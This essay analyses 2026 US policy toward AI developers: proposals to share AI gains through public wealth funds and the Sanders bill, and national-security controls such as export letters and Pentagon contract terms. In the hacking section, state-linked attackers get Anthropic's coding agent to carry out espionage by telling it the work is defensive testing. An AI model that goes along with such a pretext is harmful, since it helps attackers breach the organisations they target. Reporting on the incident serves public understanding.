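# Sharing AI gains and controlling AI for national security: conflicts in government policy toward AI developers

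## Distributive goals, strategic goals and the tools governments use

Governments get involved with companies that build advanced artificial intelligence for two broad reasons: to give the public a share of the wealth AI creates, and to keep a militarily important technology under national control. In the summer of 2026, the US government pursued both goals with the same companies. In early June, President Trump was discussing voluntary share stakes in AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). On June 12, his administration ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to keep its two most advanced models from all foreign nationals, and the company shut them off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration,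 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few vetted users, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis firm RANE. Within days, news broke that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that this would give Washington a vested interest in its own decisions about limiting the release of OpenAI models.

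### The two goals and their parts

The distributive goal is to spread AI's gains to the public as money, access to the technology, or a vote on how it is governed. This division follows Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), who found in *Democratising AI* that people used "democratising" to mean four things: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Money corresponds to profits and a vote to governance. Access covers both use and development, since some people want to run an AI system and others want to modify it or build their own.

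Money can reach people as a yearly payment, lower taxes or public services. Access can mean a free chatbot, cheap computing time for a university, or a model that anyone may download. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper compares the spread of access with mass literacy campaigns and with bringing electricity to remote places, according to The Decoder's summary, *Less work, equal pay*. Votes can take the form of ordinary legislation, citizens' assemblies or seats on company boards. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 combines money and votes by giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, with voting shares it could use to block harmful decisions, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

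A government can provide any one of these without the others. A citizen who receives an AI dividend, for example, has no say over what the company builds next. Seger and colleagues point out that the parts can also conflict, since people who do get a say may use it to restrict access. They also describe a case in which the public loses very little when access is restricted. An AI tool for discovering drugs can help a malicious user find new toxins, while the people who need it are mostly pharmaceutical researchers. If a designated user runs the tool under controlled conditions and the medicines go to whoever needs them, the public still benefits. Whether a limit on access defeats the distributive goal therefore depends on whether the gains reach people some other way.

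The strategic goal is the aim of using, securing or withholding AI so that the state keeps an advantage over rivals and can protect itself from attack. It may seem odd that a government has to pursue this at all, when companies already compete fiercely to build the best models. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, explain when the market is not enough. They rate a good or technology with a rough formula:

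strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or agency making the decision. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which nations are rivals over those side effects, so that one country's gain does not spread to the others. It does not refer to state ownership. Because the three factors are multiplied, a low score on any one lowers the overall score. Machine guns matter in war, but armies can buy them easily, so they score low. Basic medical research has large side benefits, but these spread to rivals too. An advanced AI model with hacking skills could score high on all three. The developer collects the revenue from each foreign sale, but the whole country bears the risk that a foreign military will use the model to attack its networks.

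For AI, the strategic goal has four parts:

- Speed: domestic developers reach each new capability before foreign ones do.
- Priority use: the state's own forces and agencies get the systems they need, ahead of other customers if supply is short.
- Secrecy: developers guard their training methods and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
- Denial: rivals cannot buy or use the technology, even where a developer would gladly sell it to them.

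The strategic goals within "national security" conflict with each other, and can do so even when no distributive goal is involved. Foreign sales help pay for research, so blocking them to deny rivals technology can slow domestic development. Ding and Dafoe observe that export restrictions often hold back the innovation system of the country that imposes them. RANE similarly argued that the June measures threatened to slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

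### The tools

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools for dealing with companies. The relevant difference between them is whether each tool brings income to the public, gives the state control, or does both.

| Tool | Income for the public | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Yes | Little |
| Non-voting shares | Yes, from dividends or a sale | None |
| Voting shares | Yes, from dividends or a sale | Yes, in proportion to the votes |
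| Golden share | Little or none | Yes, over named decisions |
| Public wealth fund | Yes | Only if its shares carry votes |
| Procurement | None; the state pays | Some, through contract terms |
| Export controls | Normally none | Yes, over foreign access |
| Defense Production Act orders | None; the state pays | Yes, over whose order comes first |
| Full nationalization | Yes, along with any losses | Complete |

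A tax takes money from a company but leaves its managers in charge. Axios lists several versions for AI, including a percentage of pre-tax income and a charge on each token, the small unit of text developers use to measure a model's work. A tax can still influence behavior by changing prices. For example, the robot tax Bill Gates proposed in 2017 could slow automation as well as raise revenue. In wartime, governments have often used an excess profits tax, which applies only to profits above a level the law defines as normal.

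Shares make the government a part-owner. Voting shares let it help choose directors and approve major decisions, while non-voting shares bring only a claim on profits. A 2 percent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, by Axios' arithmetic. But a share produces cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells, so even a valuable stake may give the public no money for years. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the hosts raised this problem about the government's stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. The stake's value had soared, but one host doubted that the government would ever sell, and the other warned that a sale would push the price down.

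A golden share, by contrast, gives the government a veto over decisions named in the company's articles, such as a foreign takeover or the sale of a key factory, but usually little or no claim on profits. Britain kept one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce when it privatised the company in 1987. A golden share lets a government that only wants to prevent a few specific acts do so at almost no cost.

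A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or pay for things on their behalf. Alaska's fund, financed by oil royalties, paid each resident about $1,000 in 2025, according to the CFR podcast. Whether such a fund also gives the government control over the companies it invests in depends on the fund's rules. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants any public stake in AI companies to be held by a fund with capped or suspended voting rights, outside the control of the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He fears that a state acting as shareholder, customer and regulator at once would go easy on its own companies. The Sanders bill would instead have a public commission use the fund's voting rights.

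Procurement lets the state write conditions into its contracts. A company that depends on the revenue has reason to accept them, but it can refuse. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) clashed openly over the military use of AI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute made control of AI developers a public question.

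Export controls require a company to get a license before supplying certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. They can apply at home too, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee may count as an export. The Commerce Department usually publishes its rules, but it can also tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular item now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China before it used them for AI models in June. Licensing normally earns the public nothing, though Kalash mentions that Washington has experimented with taking a share of the revenue from strategic chip exports.

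The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president compel a company to accept orders for national defense and fill them ahead of its other customers. The company is still paid, but it can't choose whom to serve first. An AI developer could therefore have to hand over computing capacity that paying users were waiting for. Congress had industrial goods such as steel and aircraft in mind, and it is much less certain how far the act could force a developer to build or alter a model. The act may also come to cover the government's share purchases, since by July 2026 a House bill to renew it included a legal framework for them, according to the CFR podcast.

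Under full nationalization, the state owns the whole company, so it collects all the profits, makes all the decisions and bears all the losses. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, so taking over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more would be very expensive.

Governments also take shares in companies for strategic reasons, so the tools don't divide neatly into taxes and shares for distributive goals and vetoes and licenses for strategic ones. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had counted 30 announced deals since January 2025 in which the US government took shares or something similar, worth $26.7 billion in all. Jonathan Hillman, who built the count, told the CFR podcast that most of the deals were in strategically important fields where private investors were not putting in enough money. Those are reasons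 of supply and defense, so a government's ownership of shares is not by itself evidence that it means to share the proceeds.

### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization means that a government directs a private company through contracts, rules, vetoes or partial ownership, without taking it over. Cheng and Katzke (2024) introduced the term to the AI debate in *Soft Nationalization*, where they predicted that national security concerns would push the US government to take control of advanced AI development step by step. Kalash argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, if equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes count.

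The government exercises some of this control without a formal instrument. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order earlier that month had set up an officially voluntary program for testing advanced models, but two think tanks with very different politics concluded that it was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the program a de facto system of involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it is voluntary in name only, and reports that the administration completed the program's framework in August without making it public. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models because of a government letter has reason to comply without receiving one itself.

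The concept is easy to apply too broadly. Banks, airlines and drug makers also operate under licenses, inspections and large public contracts, and hardly anyone calls them nationalized. The term is most useful where officials steer particular companies case by case rather than applying one published rule to all of them. The events of June 2026 still meet that narrower standard. Axios' *AI+ Government* described them at the time as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, without clear rules.

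### What counts as a collision

A collision is a decision in which serving one goal meant giving up some of the other. The definition is deliberately narrow. Politicians often praise both goals in the same speech, and governments drop many public-benefit schemes because they cost too much or lack votes in the legislature. Such cases are not collisions and don't count as a win for either goal, because nobody had to choose between the two.

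To test whether distributive and strategic goals conflicted in a historical case, a researcher has to establish what each side wanted beforehand, what the government decided, and who bore the loss. The last point is the easiest to get wrong, because companies lose in many cases where the two goals do not conflict. For example, a wartime government might put a steep tax on arms makers. If the factories keep running at full capacity, the public gains revenue, the army gets its weapons, and only the shareholders are poorer, so the conflict is between the state and investors. The two goals conflict if manufacturers refuse contracts until the government softens the tax, because officials then have to give up either revenue or weapons.

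The June order to Anthropic passes the test for a collision, on a small scale. The Commerce Department wanted to keep two models from foreigners, and ordinary customers wanted to keep using them. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so Americans lost access as well. The loss was short because the department withdrew the order on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records. OpenAI's offer of shares did not force a choice between the two goals when the company made it, so it was not a collision, even though both goals were under discussion.

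The test misses conflicts that officials avoid in advance. Officials who expect the military to object may never propose a public share, which leaves no decision to examine. Counting open conflicts will therefore tend to understate the influence of whichever side the other has learned not to challenge.

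## The case for giving the public a share of AI gains

People who want the public to own part of the AI industry usually begin by pointing out that developers train language models on text, code and images that a large part of humanity helped to produce. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls this accumulated knowledge a public resource far more valuable than oil. He wants the public to share in the wealth it generates, as Alaskans and Norwegians do with oil. He also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge."

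Sanders makes two arguments, and only the second supports an equal payment to each citizen. The first is that AI companies took the work of writers, artists and programmers without asking or paying. The remedy for that is to pay the people whose work was taken, so a retired bus driver who never published anything would have no claim. The second is that everyone inherits things like the English language and calculus, and nobody in particular owns them, so a company that turns them into a product owes something to everyone.

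The difficulty with the inheritance argument is that it applies to nearly every industry. Drug companies rely on two centuries of published chemistry, and hardly anyone proposes to take half their shares for that reason. Supporters can answer that AI differs in degree, because inherited knowledge is a model's raw material, not just background, and because the model may replace the people who supplied that material.

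### Wages, profits and ownership

The economic case rests on the possibility that AI will replace workers. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, argues that economic growth is becoming less tied to jobs, so wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots." He reports that the richest 10 percent of people in the United States own 93 percent of all shares.

Suppose an economy produces $100 of income, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. AI then raises total income to $150, but machines do so much of the work that wages fall to $50 and owners collect $100. Total income has grown by half, yet workers as a group are poorer. A public fund that owned a tenth of the capital would receive $10, the same amount the workers lost.

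Whether wages will fall like this is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, acknowledges wide disagreement about the pace and scale of the change, but thinks waiting for certainty would be a mistake. A public shareholding works a bit like insurance, because the shares pay the most if AI takes over a large part of the economy and its owners collect the proceeds, which is when people need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares are worth little, but AI has probably not displaced many workers either.

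The insurance can fail, however, if developers compete so hard that they sell their models at close to cost. AI could then replace many workers while developers earned little and the gains went to their customers. A fund that held shares only in AI developers would miss those gains, so the insurance depends partly on which companies the fund owns.

Owning shares in AI companies can give the public gains that taxes miss. Taxes on wages bring in less as wages shrink. A company that spends everything it earns on growth pays no tax on profits, even if investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies can also move reported profits to low-tax countries. A shareholder has a claim on a company's future earnings wherever it makes them, and the share price rises as soon as investors expect those earnings. Sanders therefore wants to take stock, which he considers far more valuable than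 a portion of current profits.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper also proposes taxes, according to The Decoder, including higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labor.

### From the windfall clause to shares for everyone

The current proposals have two notable forerunners. One is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report of that name. An AI developer would sign a binding promise to donate a large part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output, or more than a trillion dollars a year today. Making the promise early costs a company little, because it will probably never earn that much. But the clause brings in no money until profits reach that level, and it binds only the companies that choose to sign.

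In 2021, Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" proposed an American Equity Fund, to which companies would have to contribute without waiting for profits. As Gardels describes the plan, companies above a certain valuation would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares. If the public kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each such company after ten years and half after 28. Altman would also have taxed privately held land.

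The intended beneficiaries also changed. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the donations to benefit all of humanity, while Altman's fund and the 2026 proposals would pay American citizens. Congress is more likely to accept payments to Americans, but the argument from collective knowledge also supports paying people in other countries, because people all over the world wrote the books and code that the models learned from.

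### OpenAI's fund and the offer of 5 percent

OpenAI published its 13-page policy paper on April 6, 2026. Its central proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The fund would hold diversified, long-term investments in both AI companies and the wider set of businesses that adopt AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. Investing in both groups is a sensible response to the worry that the gains may go to AI's users rather than its developers.

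OpenAI did not explain where the fund's money would come from, leaving policymakers and AI companies to work that out together. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, describes OpenAI's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June 9.

The paper also treats access to AI separately from money. OpenAI accepts that some systems may need controls for safety, and writes that people should be able to take part in the AI economy with useful, affordable AI, without needing the most powerful models. On this view, a government could withhold the strongest models from most people without breaking the promise to share the gains.

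A more concrete offer became public in July, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's. He had raised the idea with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and had also spoken with Sanders. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* dates the talks back more than a year, to 2025.

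Unlike the April fund, this one would at first hold only AI companies. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, press accounts named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible contributors, but nothing indicated that any of them had agreed. Altman's 5 percent offer is modest compared with his 2021 tax proposal, which would have collected about that much in two years.

### The Sanders bill

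Sanders went much further. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18, as S. 4825. Although public debate has centered on OpenAI and its direct competitors, the bill covers a far larger group of companies. It applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from at least one of four activities:

- running large AI data centers;
- making chips, computers, networking equipment or storage systems for AI;
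- developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train;
- researching or making advanced robots.

A chipmaker would therefore owe the tax even if it had never trained a model on anyone's books. The argument from collective knowledge is much weaker for such a company than for a developer. The stronger argument for taxing it is that it earns a large part of the income AI generates.

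Companies that also do other business would have to spin off their AI operations within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. A corporate spin-off usually takes about a year. Some companies would also have trouble deciding what to separate. Google, for example, uses AI throughout its search engine, so it is not obvious which operations would count as AI.

Companies pay the tax by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares must create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, which then owns half the company. An investor who had 10 of the original shares now owns 5 percent of the company instead of 10 percent. The company pays no cash and keeps its chips and staff, so the existing shareholders, including employees who own stock, bear the entire cost. A company that underpays faces a penalty rate of 60 percent, which would mean issuing 150 new shares instead of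 100.

The company must hand over half of every class of shares, including the special class with extra votes that founders often hold. The fund would receive as many of those special shares as the founders have. The bill overrides any company rule that would prevent it from issuing the new shares.

Under the U.S. Senate text, the tax also applies to later share issues, although Senator Bernie Sanders's office calls it a "one-time" tax in its press release. Whenever a company issues new shares to investors or employees, it must give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $210 billion, and the fund's half is worth $105 billion. The fund has gained $5 billion without investing anything, and the older private shareholders have lost that amount. In effect, they would pay the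 fund 50 cents for every dollar the company raised. That could seriously deter AI companies from raising the large sums they use to buy computing power.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one seat each for labor, the management of large public funds, AI expertise, privacy, and "public safety or national security." Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the last one a public safety seat. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would choose the candidates for that seat after consulting the heads of the Armed Services Committee, so a defense expert could easily fill it.

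His office describes the lists as bipartisan, although the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write all seven. They would consult senior members of both parties on the relevant committees for five of the lists. The minority party's main protection is a rule that no party may have more than four members. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

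The commission would cast all the fund's votes and place as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Company directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors could pursue these goals even when this reduced profits, and nobody could sue them for it. Sanders wants the public to have the power to slow AI down, and a director with this duty could, for instance, vote to delay a profitable product until it was safer.

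Such a vote could also reduce the payments to citizens, since the fund's income depends on the same profits. The five goals do not include the country's lead over its rivals or the military's needs, so a commissioner worried about China would have to argue that falling behind was a danger to public safety.

### What the plans would pay

The two plans would pay very different amounts. OpenAI's March funding round valued the company at $852 billion, which makes a 5 percent stake worth $42.6 billion, a figure that NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) also gives. Divided among about 342 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 each. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value annually, each person would receive about $6 a year.

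| Holding | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 50 percent of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,250 | $62 |
| The whole Sanders fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

The $7 trillion estimate for the Sanders fund implies that the companies he would tax are worth $14 trillion together. Half of OpenAI would make up only about 6 percent of the fund, so most of its value would have to come from other companies. Altman's plan would also pay more if other developers joined, but paying everyone $1,000 a year from 5 percent stakes would require contributing companies worth about $137 trillion together.

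Sanders's $1,000 payment is also uncertain. His bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would have to pass a law to do so. The same money is meant to help with health care, education and housing, but a $1,000 check for everyone would use nearly all of it.

The source of the cash is also unclear. The fund would own shares, and the bill bars any payment that would require selling them. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, which is high for fast-growing technology companies, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person. The commission could use its votes to press for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and chips.

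Senator Bernie Sanders's office also promises that the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses if the shares fall. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still shrink as share prices fell, and so would the payments that people had come to expect.

### Who gets the votes

Altman has told Sanders that he too wants the public to own part of AI companies but cannot support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The disagreement is about control as well as money. If the 5 percent came as ordinary voting shares, the government would rarely have enough votes to decide anything. The two sides had not settled any terms, so the shares might not carry votes. OpenAI presents the public mainly as an investor who receives returns.

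Under the Sanders bill, the public would be a co-owner with half the votes, which is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority but not to pass one if every other shareholder objects. Because some shareholders never vote, the commission would often win votes anyway. Its representation on the boards is less certain. Sanders promised "equal representation" in his article, but the bill gives the fund only as many seats as its shares entitle it to, which depends on how each company elects its directors.

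Anthropic's published view on this point is closer to Sanders's than OpenAI's is. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill quote Anthropic as proposing a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior" and distribute AI wealth more fairly. A fund can hardly shape an industry's behavior without some influence over its companies. Sanders counts this as industry support, but a company can favor a fund without agreeing to give up half its stock. Anthropic did not join the June discussions. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described it as "sitting it out," and according to Universal Asset Owners, CNBC reported that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

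### Trump's remarks and the charge of buying favor

Trump's public argument for stakes in AI companies has been that ordinary people would make money from them. On June 5, 2026, he spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as candidates. Later that month he said that a stake would make Americans rich and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

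These reasons are mainly distributive and partly electoral. They differ from the usual grounds for the administration's other shareholdings, most of which are in industries it considers strategically important. Trump left open the size of the stakes, the voting rights and the legal method. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government stakes and called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax."

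Others doubted OpenAI's motives. Fortune (2026) reported in April that critics saw its policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism," in which talk of a new social contract would distract from the lack of binding rules. After the July report, the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* accused Altman of trying to ward off a backlash against AI and curry favor with the Trump administration. It also called the offer a bad bargain, arguing that 5 percent was either a share of hype or far too little to cover the damage. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* said, more mildly, that the plan could soften political resistance.

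The circumstances give the charge some weight. Altman was discussing a gift worth tens of billions of dollars with the same administration that had just asked OpenAI to limit its newest models, GPT-5.6, and the offer became public within days of that request. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made changes during its talks with the administration, but that Altman did not describe them in detail. Even if nobody linked the gift to the request, OpenAI had an obvious reason to want the administration's goodwill.

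OpenAI's stated reason for the stake is to give the public a share of AI's gains, Axios reported, and Altman calls public ownership the best way to do that. He proposed a tax payable in shares in 2021 and suggested a government stake in 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so he did not invent the idea to get that model released. His earlier proposals do not show why he pursued the idea with this administration in the summer of 2026. He may well have believed in the plan and also expected it to help his company.

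Contributions would be much harder to use as favors if every developer were required to make them and the officials who approve models did not control the fund. Altman's proposal that all the leading developers contribute would partly address the problem, but only if the others take part, and a voluntary scheme lets each company decide what it hopes to get in return.

The talks were still at an early stage in July, and OpenAI and the administration do not appear to have signed a deal since. An agreement on this scale would probably need an act of Congress, according to NBC Palm Springs. Sanders's bill would also have to pass Congress, which would be harder. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, although the broader idea of giving the public a share of AI profits had supporters in the industry.

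## The case for national-security control of AI developers

People who favor national-security controls on AI developers argue that an advanced model is partly a weapon, that its developer cannot protect it from a hostile state without help, and that one theft or sale could end the United States' lead over China. They think the government has to be able to act as fast as it did in 2026, when it imposed security controls without an act of Congress and issued the harshest of them in a single letter. Most plans to give the public a share of AI wealth would need Congress to act.

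### What advanced models do for attackers and armies

The most concrete evidence comes from hacking. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations, and it linked them to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the hackers told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the hackers had to check the model's work because its output included fabricated results.

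Models have become much better at this since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best models then available had made almost no progress. By July, British and American government testers found that the strongest American models could finish a simulated attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. The attack would take a human expert about twenty hours. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, as an attacker would try to do.

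The July tests also showed a limit to what controls on American companies can achieve. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, finished the same attack once in ten attempts. A foreign hacker who can't get an American model can use Kimi instead, with less success. Denying rivals access to American models therefore only delays them, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap between the models is narrowing.

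They also point out that the attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Organizations can fix those without controls on AI models. But organizations can't fix flaws they don't know about, and Anthropic reported that an early version of its Mythos model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want these abilities too. The Cairo Review describes reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency in that position wants to have the model and to keep it from its targets, who could use it to find and repair the same weaknesses first.

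### Why a company may not be able to guard a model

A model's weights take up little space. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. Anyone who stole a file like this from an American developer would have the finished model without paying to train it, and the developer could never get it back. Selling the weights would be just as irreversible. Sales of AI chips to China raise a similar worry.

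A foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, or tamper with equipment before it reaches a data center, and a company has no intelligence service of its own to warn it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, tells agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone." It also calls for agencies to help against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Distillation requires only customer accounts, so a developer can lose part of its advantage even if its weights are perfectly secure.

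These are stronger arguments for government help than for government control. Supporters of control must also argue that companies will not accept enough security voluntarily. That is plausible, because strict security slows research. A company that slows down in a close race suffers the whole setback itself, while the rest of the country shares the damage from a theft.

### Proposals for a government AI project

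Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for going further in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work within the decade and to give the first country that had it a decisive military advantage. He thought the leading companies' security was far too weak to keep their secrets from China, and that private executives should not control such a weapon. He also argued that a comfortable lead would improve safety, because a country that had one could slow down when a system looked dangerous. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running an AI project like the Manhattan Project.

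Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture of developers, cloud companies and the state, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the government to seize the companies. Once the lead was secure, the United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build such systems themselves. His plan thus included sharing AI's gains, but later and partly in return for other countries' restraint.

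In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Such a program could provoke China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see it as a bid for domination and might sabotage it. Anthropic argues both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead. According to the Cairo Review, if these claims always come together, Chinese officials may reasonably conclude that American safety rules are a way to contain China.

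The Cairo Review predicts that government control will increase in stages. The government would first require reports and tests, then approve particular releases, and finally move some development into secure facilities and give government work priority. The companies would stay private, much like arms makers, unless those steps failed or a crisis occurred. Most of what the government did in 2026 belongs to the first two stages.

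| Measure in 2026 | Legal basis | Binding on the company? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk designation, February | Procurement powers | Yes, for defense business | Still in court in August |
| Order on early access to models, June 2 | President's general authority | No | Unpublished framework in August |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Export control law | Yes | Withdrawn June 30 |
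| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June 26 | None cited | No | Broad launch cleared July 8 |
| White House Accord, September 29 | None | No | Signed by six companies |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Government agencies were already using Claude in classified systems when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on its use. Anthropic supported lawful national-security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. A military customer can argue that elected officials and courts decide what is lawful, and that a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's opinion. Anthropic's best answer is that the law may permit things that nobody could do on a large scale before AI, and that a developer may know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes.

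In February, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under procurement law, that label applies to suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems, so it fits poorly with a disagreement over contract terms. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. The administration was still defending the designation in federal court in August.

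In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures help explain their different choices. A trust whose purpose is safe AI development can appoint most of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent receives income from the business and spends it on charity, so its directors can defend a controversial contract as a way to fund good causes.

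Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum binds developers only through their contracts, so a developer can still decline one. This is one reason Trump also told agencies to buy from several suppliers.

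The memorandum partly matches Anthropic's position on surveillance. It prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," but leaves the government to decide what is authorized and lawful, a decision Anthropic wanted to keep partly for itself.

### The June order on early access

The executive order of June 2 followed Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked developers to share their models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled that draft on May 21 because he feared it would hold back American companies in their competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). In this case he put the speed of American development ahead of early government access, although both were meant to serve national security.

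The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. It applies to "covered frontier models," which the director of the NSA designates after a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials and the developer then choose together which partners get the model early, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

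Trump cited no particular statute and said that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme that lacked plausible support in law.

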